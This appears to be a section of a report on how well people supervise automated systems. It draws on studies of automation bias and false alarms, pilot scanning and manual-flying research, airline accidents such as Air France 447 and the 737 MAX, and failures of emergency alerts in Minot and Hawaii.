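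Moray and Inagaki also worried about blame, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). The label is also used well beyond automation. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss in 2015, a team that had walked along an open railway line without trouble that morning walked along it again after lunch, and all of them agreed that they had been complacent.

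Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, has suggested asking instead whether people misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. In the formula, someone who misjudges a risk may have the wrong value for p. Someone who accepts it may have p right but care less about L, or find the check too much trouble. Information about past failures could help people who misjudge the risk but would make little difference to those who accept it.

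### When most alarms are false

When failures are rare, most of the alarms meant to tell a person when to look can be false, even if the device is very accurate. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and also goes off in 1% of normal cases. The table shows the results for a million cases.

| How common faults are | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
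| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the middle row, the alarm catches 990 of 1,000 faults. It also goes off in 1% of the 999,000 normal cases, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Catching every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%.

Another way to improve the odds is to add a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 91% of the alarms that passed both checks would then be real, although the two checks together would miss about 2% of faults. A human supervisor could in principle be the second check, but only by looking at separate evidence, which people tend not to do when they have automation bias.

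People notice how often an alarm is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants in their experiment responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were real. Someone who did this with the alarm in the middle row would respond to it about 9% of the time. If they couldn't tell which alarms were real, they would ignore about 91% of the real ones.

By the checking rule, ignoring these alarms would be a serious mistake. The chance of a fault is about 9% after an alarm, compared with one in 1,000 before it. At the costs given earlier, responding is worth about £450 and costs £2. A supervisor who ignored the alarms would therefore be complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's strict standard, unless there were too many to answer. That can happen, as at the trading firms where the FCA found a few staff dealing with large volumes of alerts.

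Professionals don't always respond like the people in Bliss's experiment. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions from live operations at five American control centres. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Unlike an operator who looks up only when an alarm sounds, they watch the traffic directly and can judge an alert against what they already know.

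### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation takes attention away from the raw information, more automation should leave supervisors less prepared. To test this, researchers need a way to compare amounts of automation, such as the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Automation* (1997). At level four, the computer suggests one action. At level five, it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level seven, it acts first and then informs the person, and at level ten, it ignores the person altogether.

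Later researchers combined such levels with the kind of work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. They call the combination the degree of automation. An aircraft that displays the distance to nearby traffic has a lower degree of automation than one that chooses a turn to avoid it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work while the machine was functioning properly, but they performed worse when it failed and tended to know less about what was going on. The harm was greatest when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

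If a machine's failures matter a great deal, the practical advice is to let it organise the information but leave the decision to a person. This advice is based on a modest eighteen experiments with quite different tasks, though, and most of the research on the subject used simplified simulations.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the idea on licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear, and questioned whether designers should rely on one found in much simpler tasks.

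Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the nuclear study had not properly created the situation the lumberjack effect concerns, in which people rely on automation and it fails. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued in turn that human-factors researchers define failure too narrowly. In a real plant, the automation may do the wrong thing for the circumstances even when every component works as designed.

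The disagreement is unresolved. The meta-analysis has more data, but the nuclear study is much closer to real work. Licensed operators are scarce, so studies of them tend to be small and can miss a moderate effect. But nuclear operators work in crews, follow detailed procedures and have many independent instruments, any of which might protect them from a problem that affects a student alone at a screen. Designers can reasonably treat the trade-off as a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict how a trained crew will perform.

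### From students to professionals

Professionals err in the same direction as the students in the laboratory studies, but the percentages from those studies should not be applied to them. The students had little practice and nothing at stake, which probably exaggerated their errors. But they also knew they were in an experiment and saw several failures within an hour or two, which probably made each failure easier to notice.

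Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted test mammograms into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the session was also more obviously a test, but the result fits what vigilance researchers had found in experiments with dials and with students.

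Experience seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

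Training in the technology may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Doctors who received some deliberately faulty advice from a language model scored about 73% on diagnostic cases, compared with about 85% for those who received only sound advice. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* and warned that complicated explanations of a machine's advice can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

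Differences between jobs matter as well as differences between people. The National Research Council cautioned in 1997 that most knowledge about automation came from cockpits and, to a lesser extent, factories and process plants, and that some of it might not apply even to air traffic controllers. A detection rate from a flight simulation is even less likely to apply to someone watching a trading program or a transmitter.

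## How well do airline crews monitor automation and take over from it?

Experiments in cockpit simulators show that airline pilots often miss changes in what the automation is doing, even though they should be better than most people at catching a machine's mistakes. They train for years, work with a colleague and have several instruments that show the same information.

### What pilots look at

An airliner's autopilot works in modes, such as one that holds an altitude and another that follows a descent path calculated by the flight management computer. Pilots select some mode changes, and the automation makes others by itself. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on each pilot's main display, shows the current modes. The same display also shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude, which pilots call raw data.

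In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how pilots use these displays. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw 2000) had described the set-up before the results were available. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. Three times during the hour-long flight, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that was wrong for that stage of the flight, while the aircraft kept flying normally.

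*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a research review for the FAA, reports that the pilots studied spent only 2.5% of their scanning time on the flight mode annunciator. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked directly at each false mode it displayed, but only one pilot noticed, once, that the mode was wrong. The main problem for those who looked was understanding what they saw.

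The test was a little unfair, because a pilot who saw the aircraft flying correctly had some reason to ignore an odd label. Raw data are a good check on many faults but can reveal a problem late. In the same flight, changing the cruising altitude put the automation into a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent unless the pilot took an extra step. The altitude looked right until the descent was due, and only the annunciator warned of the problem earlier.

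Other studies also found that pilots miss many mode changes. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which 30–40% went undetected, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. In a 2006 simulator study that Sarter describes, the pilot flying looked at the annunciator after 56% of mode changes and the other pilot after 65%. If they missed changes independently, both would miss about 15%:

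(1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.15

If both pilots tended to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 35%. Their misses are probably not independent, because Sarter found that the two pilots scan in nearly the same way during approaches.

Crews can watch the modes more closely when they have reason to. In a NASA simulation of 40 different approaches, some with faults or bad weather, the pilot flying glanced at the annunciator every 9.5 seconds on average and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. Approaches are short and busy, so these figures may be a poor guide to a long cruise. In another study, six crews had to discover that the captain's and first officer's airspeed displays disagreed. Those who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the fault sooner.

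### What pilots think about

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 working 747 pilots to fly a simulated arrival into New York and report every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, something else about the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

The pilots could let the computer manage the whole descent or plan more of it themselves. When the computer managed it, they thought less about the immediate task (27% of answers, compared with 50%) and more about the rest of the flight (56%, compared with 29%). This supports the usual argument that automation frees pilots to think ahead.

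Pilots had unrelated thoughts about as often when the computer was in charge (18%) as when they did more of the planning (21%). How well the flight was going made more difference. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21% of answers when they were meeting their assigned altitudes and speeds, but in only 7% when they were missing them. A pilot on a smooth flight is therefore more likely to be thinking about something else when a fault appears.

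The comparison between levels of automation is weak because the pilots chose their own level and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. Those who chose more automation may also have used it at easier moments.

### Flying by hand and navigating from memory

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots could still do the work that automation had taken over. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, flew a simulator with different systems switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

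The pilots flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows how to steer), they left their course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

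The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted height.

Fifteen pilots tuned the old radio navigation equipment correctly, so most had not forgotten how to use it, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

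Pilots' skill at scanning instruments and moving the controls may last longer than their skill at mental navigation, because a drifting needle prompts each correction. After enough practice, making these corrections takes little conscious thought. Mental navigation provides fewer prompts, so the pilot has to remember what comes next, work out where the aircraft is and notice when it is time to act. Forgetting a step may have no visible effect for several minutes. Similarly, a 1971 study found that after four months without flying, pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact but their procedural skills were much weaker.

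The two skills also get different amounts of practice. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but pilots still fly part of most trips by hand. Volpe's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017) cites the engineering professor Amy Pritchett's estimate that they do so for two to seven minutes of an average flight. None of the 16 practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer. Some of the difference may therefore come from practice rather than the nature of the skills.

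Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). They suggest that following the computer's work maintains navigation skills. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots were also tested only once, so the study can't show how good each had been before using automation.

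The evidence on hand-flying is mixed too. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) cites a study of 110 professional pilots in which instructors rated those who used automation lower on both instrument checks and manual flying.

### Noticing a fault is only the first step

In the last part of the experiment, Casner and colleagues gave the pilots three faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them.

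| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

The pilots noticed almost every fault, but many followed the faulty instrument anyway or worked out the problem only after the aircraft had strayed from its intended path. A study that measured only detection would therefore have overstated their performance. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude.

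The airspeed fault was the hardest to survive, because every airspeed instrument was wrong. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the usual remedy is to lower the nose. Fourteen of the 16 pilots did so at the first stall warning, but half the group then triggered between 4 and 13 warnings. Pilots who had practised dealing with confusing instrument readings in airline training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar faults.

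### Eastern Air Lines 401: nobody watched the altitude

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet over the Everglades, and at 11:36 pm the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Two pilots, a flight engineer and an off-duty maintenance specialist were in the cockpit. The captain sent the engineer below to look at the nose wheel while the pilots worked on the light.

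The autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because one of the pilots had leaned on the control column, and the aircraft began a gentle descent. At 11:40:38 a half-second chime at the engineer's station signalled that the aircraft had left its selected altitude, but nobody remarked on it. About a minute later a controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar, but only asked how things were coming along.

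The first officer noticed something wrong with the altitude at 11:42:05. The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. The nose wheel was down, but the bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

The pilots had working altimeters and 94 seconds between the chime and the crash. Stopping the gentle descent would have taken a few seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the landing-gear problem had distracted the crew from monitoring the instruments for the last four minutes. Having more people in the cockpit did not help, because nobody was assigned to watch the flight. Better information might have helped, since a brief chime is easy to miss and the controller could have told the crew their altitude.

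### Air France 447: four minutes to understand a stall

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot can't fly safely without reliable speeds, so it disconnected. This left two copilots flying the aircraft at night, near a storm, while the captain rested. This timeline follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

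| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust; one copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins; the copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling back |
| About 02:11:10 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, near 38,000 feet, and begins to fall |
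| 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the stall warning stops a few seconds later |
| 02:13:32 | The copilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board |

The crew noticed the missing speed readings within about 11 seconds, and the fault lasted only about a minute. The aircraft had been flying level at 35,000 feet, and the standard response was to hold a suitable attitude and engine power. Instead, the copilot's first inputs sent it into a steep climb that used up its speed. The other copilot told him to go back down, but he did not lower the nose enough. By the time the continuous stall warning began, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the risk of a stall had become a more serious problem than the missing readings.

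The pilots could see the aircraft's attitude, and the altimeters showed it falling by about 10,000 feet a minute. But no instrument showed the angle of the air meeting the wings, and the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle sensors' readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed readings and the warning returned, so lowering the nose could seem to cause the stall.

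The BEA concluded that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the correct procedure and never diagnosed the stall. It also found that the copilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The captain returned to the cockpit nearly three minutes before the crash, but he had missed the climb that explained what he saw. Bainbridge had warned about operators who, like him, have to catch up during an emergency.

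Most of the simulator pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, whereas the copilot on Air France 447 kept raising it. But the simulator pilots knew they were in a test, and they did not have to control an airliner at high altitude in the dark after a sudden handover.

### Asiana 214: the autothrottle was on but not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The airport's glide slope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. An instructor sat beside him and a relief pilot sat behind.

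The aircraft was too high at about 1,600 feet, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. He had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it did not control the speed. He believed the autothrottle would still add power if the aircraft became too slow.

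At 500 feet, about half a minute before impact, the speed was near its target of 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending too fast. It kept slowing, to a minimum of 103 knots. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the pilots called for the landing to be abandoned in the last two seconds. The aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

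The annunciator showed HOLD, the speed display showed the loss of speed, and the thrust levers were visibly at idle. A pilot who knew what HOLD meant would have known to watch the speed. But the crew could have saved the aircraft without understanding the mode if they had kept checking the speed, so they also failed to pay attention.

The NTSB blamed the crew for mishandling the descent, monitoring the speed inadequately and abandoning the landing too late. It also found that the mistake was more likely because the automatic systems were complex and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them inadequately.

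### The Boeing 737 MAX: a system its pilots had not heard of

The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make it handle like older 737s when its nose was high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A pilot could counter it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

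On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, soon after it left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then gave the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft crashed into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The crew could feel the nose going down and see the trim wheels turning. They also had a shaking control column, a false stall warning, and conflicting speed and altitude readings, but no message identified MCAS. Barshi cites researchers who describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong", which fits MCAS well.

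In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise when MCAS was pushing the nose down and respond within a few seconds, as they would to any runaway stabiliser. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They also criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about the system, and faults in maintenance and crew performance.

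After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to deal with this failure. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the crew called for the switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor. Cutting the power stopped MCAS, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

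Knowing about MCAS was therefore not enough to save the aircraft. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS played a central part, but thought the report should have said more about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

### What accidents leave out

Sarter quotes a 1994 NTSB view that inadequate monitoring was behind more than 80% of accidents. The underlying study found monitoring failures in 31 of 37 accidents, but it included only major accidents for which investigators had at least partly blamed the crew. A study of all accidents might have produced a much lower figure.

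Even a figure from all accidents would not show how often monitoring fails. Suppose automation makes 10,000 dangerous mistakes, and every mistake that crews miss causes an accident. If crews catch 99.9% of the mistakes, there are ten accidents, and if they catch only 90%, there are 1,000. In both cases, investigators would find poor monitoring in every accident.

A better estimate needs evidence from ordinary flights. In 2013 a working group set up by the FAA and the industry published the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, a study of how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. According to NBAA (2014), the American business aviation association, the study drew on accidents, incidents, normal operations and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. The report credits automatic systems with a large part in aviation's safety record, but it also describes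 continuing weaknesses in manual flying, mode selection and programming the flight management computer.

Its first finding, however, was that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, drawing on the working group's data, wrote that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Accidents are so rare that crews must be handling nearly all of these malfunctions safely.

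This is strong evidence that pilots routinely deal with faulty equipment, but not that they prevent a crash on every fifth flight, because many malfunctions are minor and most come with a warning or an obvious symptom. Observers recorded the malfunctions from inside the cockpit, so crews may have been more careful than usual. The count could also omit silent mode changes that nobody noticed.

The fairest comparisons are between crews that faced the same fault. The BEA found 13 well-documented cases before the Air France 447 accident in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Four of the crews did not identify the problem, and the records gave little sign that any had followed the memorised procedure. Crews usually fared much better than the accident suggests, but some may have survived because the fault was brief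 and they mostly left the controls alone.

Crews have also prevented crashes when a fault developed too fast for them to prevent injuries. In October 2008, false sensor data made the computers on Qantas flight 72 push the nose of an A330 down twice over the Indian Ocean. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond immediately. At least 119 people were injured, mostly because they hit the cabin ceiling or fell. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed with everyone alive.

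The aircraft used for Lion Air 610 had the same MCAS failure on a flight the previous evening. The crew of that flight had not heard of MCAS either, but they treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, cut power to the motor that moves it and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit may have helped. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the cut-off switches, so the engineers and the next morning's crew did not learn how serious the fault was or how the earlier crew had stopped it.

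## What happened when emergency warnings depended on automated stations or one operator?

Switching off a faulty transmitter makes it safe, but a station fails if it is silent when people need a warning. American broadcasters carry official warnings through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). The FCC first let ordinary stations run unattended in December 1995, so a warning can now reach a station with nobody there to read it out.

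### The path of a warning

More than 2,000 government agencies can issue alerts through a computer gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). An official writes an alert or picks a prepared one, and broadcasters' equipment collects it from the gateway over the internet. The same alert can go to mobile phones through a parallel system, Wireless Emergency Alerts.

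An older route, called a daisy chain, works without the internet. One station broadcasts the alert with bursts of sound that encode the type of emergency, the area and the time the alert expires. Equipment at other stations detects and decodes these bursts, then rebroadcasts the alert, which more stations may pick up in turn.

| Stage | What happens | Can a person stop a false alert here? |
|---|---|---|
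| Issue | An official writes or selects the alert | Yes, and the agency decides how many people must approve it |
| Federal gateway | A computer accepts the signed alert and passes it on | No |
| Decoding | Station equipment reads the alert and checks whether it covers the station's area | No, because staff chose the areas beforehand |
| Broadcast | The alert interrupts the programme | Only at an attended station that has set its equipment to wait for a person |

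An agency that can't send a coded alert can still telephone a station and ask someone to read out a warning. Police in Minot, North Dakota, tried this in the middle of the night in January 2002.

### Minot: the unanswered telephone

At about 1:37 a.m. on 18 January, a freight train derailed just outside Minot. Five tank cars burst and released about 146,700 gallons of ammonia, a fertiliser that is dangerous to breathe. The cloud spread over an area with about 11,600 people, killing one man and injuring 333 others, according to the NTSB's *Derailment of Canadian Pacific Railway Freight Train 292-16* (2004).

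The train's conductor called 911 almost immediately. By 1:41 the operators were telling callers to stay indoors and close their windows, but they could reach only the people who called. By 2:37 officials had decided to keep residents in their homes rather than evacuate them. They then contacted the local media and sounded the outdoor sirens.

Minot had two designated emergency broadcasters. The radio station, KCJB-AM, had one person at work, and the police department's calls went unanswered. The television station, KMOT, had no overnight crew, so the police rang its news director at home. Warnings eventually went out on radio and cable television, but many residents didn't hear them because the derailment had cut power to 2,820 homes and businesses. The neighbourhood nearest the crash was also out of range of the sirens.

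People still disagree about who was to blame. On the day, the governor thought Minot officials had responded well (Thompson, 2002, *Derailment causes toxic cloud over Minot*). Critics of media consolidation later blamed KCJB's owner, Clear Channel, which owned most of the town's commercial radio stations and filled much of their airtime with programmes made elsewhere. The company replied that someone had been on duty and that local officials had failed to use the EAS.

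These accounts differ partly because they explain different failures. The police could get a warning on the air by telephoning someone at a station or by sending a coded alert that the station's equipment would relay automatically. The town's stations stayed silent only because neither method worked. Critics who focus on the unanswered telephone blame thin staffing, while those who focus on the missing coded alert blame officials or their equipment.

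The NTSB account supports the first complaint but contradicts the popular claim that KCJB was empty. It describes telephone calls to the stations but doesn't establish whether the EAS equipment at the police department and the station could have carried a coded alert. Automation alone is the weakest explanation, because a fully automated station with working equipment would have relayed a coded alert without anyone picking up a telephone.

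Answering the call might not have saved the man who died. He and his wife had tried to flee in their truck soon after the derailment and crashed into a house. He collapsed outside, and someone in the house reported this to 911 at about 2:06, so a broadcast at 2:37 would have been too late for him. An automatic alert a few minutes after the conductor's call might have persuaded the couple to stay indoors, if they still had power or a battery radio.

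### Hawaii: one mistaken officer

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC staff's first reconstruction of the event.

The agency had been practising for a missile attack for months. In each drill, someone pretended to call from the US military's Pacific Command, and the warning officers responded by sending a test message that went no further than FEMA's gateway. The agency often ran these drills without notice to make them realistic. It held six in the eight days before the false alert, far more than normal, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

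The night supervisor decided to run a drill during the 8 a.m. shift change because it would be harder to respond then. The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the departing night officers, and so was not in position to supervise the day shift.

At 8:05 the night supervisor played a recording over the telephone to three day-shift officers. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill", which were from the script for a real alert, not the drill script. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The other officers understood that it was a drill.

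At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes". The gateway distributed the alert automatically, as designed. A minute later the officer's mobile phone sounded the alert, the first sign in the room that it had gone to the public.

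The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its staff initially could not tell whether the officer had sent the live alert deliberately or had known it was a drill and picked the live alert by accident. In its final report in April, the FCC accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

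### Why the click was not a second check

A confirmation screen can catch a slip, such as selecting the wrong menu item. It is much less useful against a mistaken belief, because the same person confirms the choice using the same information. For example, an officer who mistakenly thinks a missile is coming is sure they want to send the alert.

The screen was poor even at catching slips. It used the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the text that was about to go out, so an officer who had clicked "yes" in every drill would have seen nothing unusual after selecting a live alert by mistake.

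The value of an approval depends on how often it would stop a mistake that someone has already made:

P(false alert) = P(first officer is mistaken) × P(approval, given that mistake)

Suppose an officer mistakes a drill for an attack once in 100 drills. If a colleague must approve the alert and would approve that mistake one time in ten, a false alert goes out once in 1,000 drills. If the same officer approves the alert, they will almost certainly approve their own mistake, so a false alert still goes out about once in 100 drills.

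In Hawaii, the other officers knew it was a drill, so asking any of them would probably have prevented the alert. But they had all heard the same misleading recording, so their judgement wasn't fully independent. If the recording had left out "exercise", a second officer might have approved the alert, and only a call back to Pacific Command would have revealed the mistake.

### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

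The agency discovered its mistake quickly. By 8:10 its director had told the governor that the alert was false and confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch. But the agency did not send a correction through the alerting systems until 8:45. The table breaks down the delay using Wiley's timeline.

| Period | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:08 | Finding out that the alert had gone to the public | 1 |
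| 8:08–8:27 | Telling officials and broadcasters, cancelling repeats, posting on social media | 19 |
| 8:27–8:31 | Choosing a type of alert for the correction and consulting FEMA | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | Writing and sending the correction | 14 |

The cancellation at 8:12 instructed equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not remove the message from phones that already showed it or tell people they were safe. The agency first corrected the alert publicly in a social media post at 8:20. The governor shared the post four minutes later. He could not do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.

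Federal inspectors later found that the agency had contacted FEMA twice for help, although it did not need FEMA's approval to issue a correction, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. This confusion about authority caused little of the delay, since the discussion and the call together took only about four minutes. Most of the delay occurred because nobody had prepared a correction or decided how to send one. There was also no special code for withdrawing an alert, but the chair of Hawaii's broadcast-alert committee said in TV Technology's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws* that this was no excuse, because the agency could have used another code.

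The agency's staff detected the error and knew enough to correct it, but they had no ready means of doing so. Their supervision was therefore close to nominal in correcting the error.

### False alerts from intruders

The Hawaii alert came from an authorised agency, but other false alerts have come from intruders who took over a broadcaster's equipment. In February 2013 hackers used American stations to broadcast an emergency message about a zombie attack. In another case, hackers got into internet-connected EAS equipment and sent cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, false alerts about a "radiological hazard".

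In November 2025 intruders hijacked two radio stations, KFNC near Houston and WRIQ near Richmond, Virginia, through the link that carries programmes from the studio to the transmitter. At many stations this link uses small network devices made by Barix. The intruders redirected these devices to their own audio stream, which included Emergency Alert System tones and obscene language, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025).

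At WRIQ, an automatic safeguard helped the intruders. When the equipment detected silence, it switched to a backup audio source that they had compromised, Media Confidential (2025) reported. The equipment could detect whether there was sound but not whether it was the station's own programme, which a listener would have recognised at once. In Houston, staff shut off the hijacked feed and restored normal programming within an hour, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025). That is much slower than the three minutes the FCC allows for the most serious transmitter faults.

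Stations can also air false tones without being hacked. In 2023, more than 500 public radio stations aired a programme containing EAS tones when there was no emergency. Its distributor, American Public Media Group, agreed in December 2025 to pay $86,400, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *American Public Media Settles With FCC Over False EAS Tones*.

In these cases, stations broadcast false tones without anyone there deciding to issue a warning, though other stations did not necessarily relay the tones as alerts. The FCC warns that some types of station could pass a false alert on to other stations. Hawaii is the better example of automatic relay, because one click sent a false message to phones, radios and televisions across the state.

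### Delaying a true warning or spreading a false one

A real warning in Minot was delayed because it depended on someone answering the telephone, while an operator in Hawaii sent a false one because nobody else had to approve it. Requiring a person at every station would reduce the risk of false warnings but increase the risk of delaying real ones.

The delays would add up along the daisy chain. Suppose a warning has to pass through four stations, each with a 90% chance that someone is there and approves it promptly. The chance that it gets through all four promptly is

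0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so about a third of true warnings would be late or lost. A second person at the agency that issues the alert would be needed only once, and could be in the same room.

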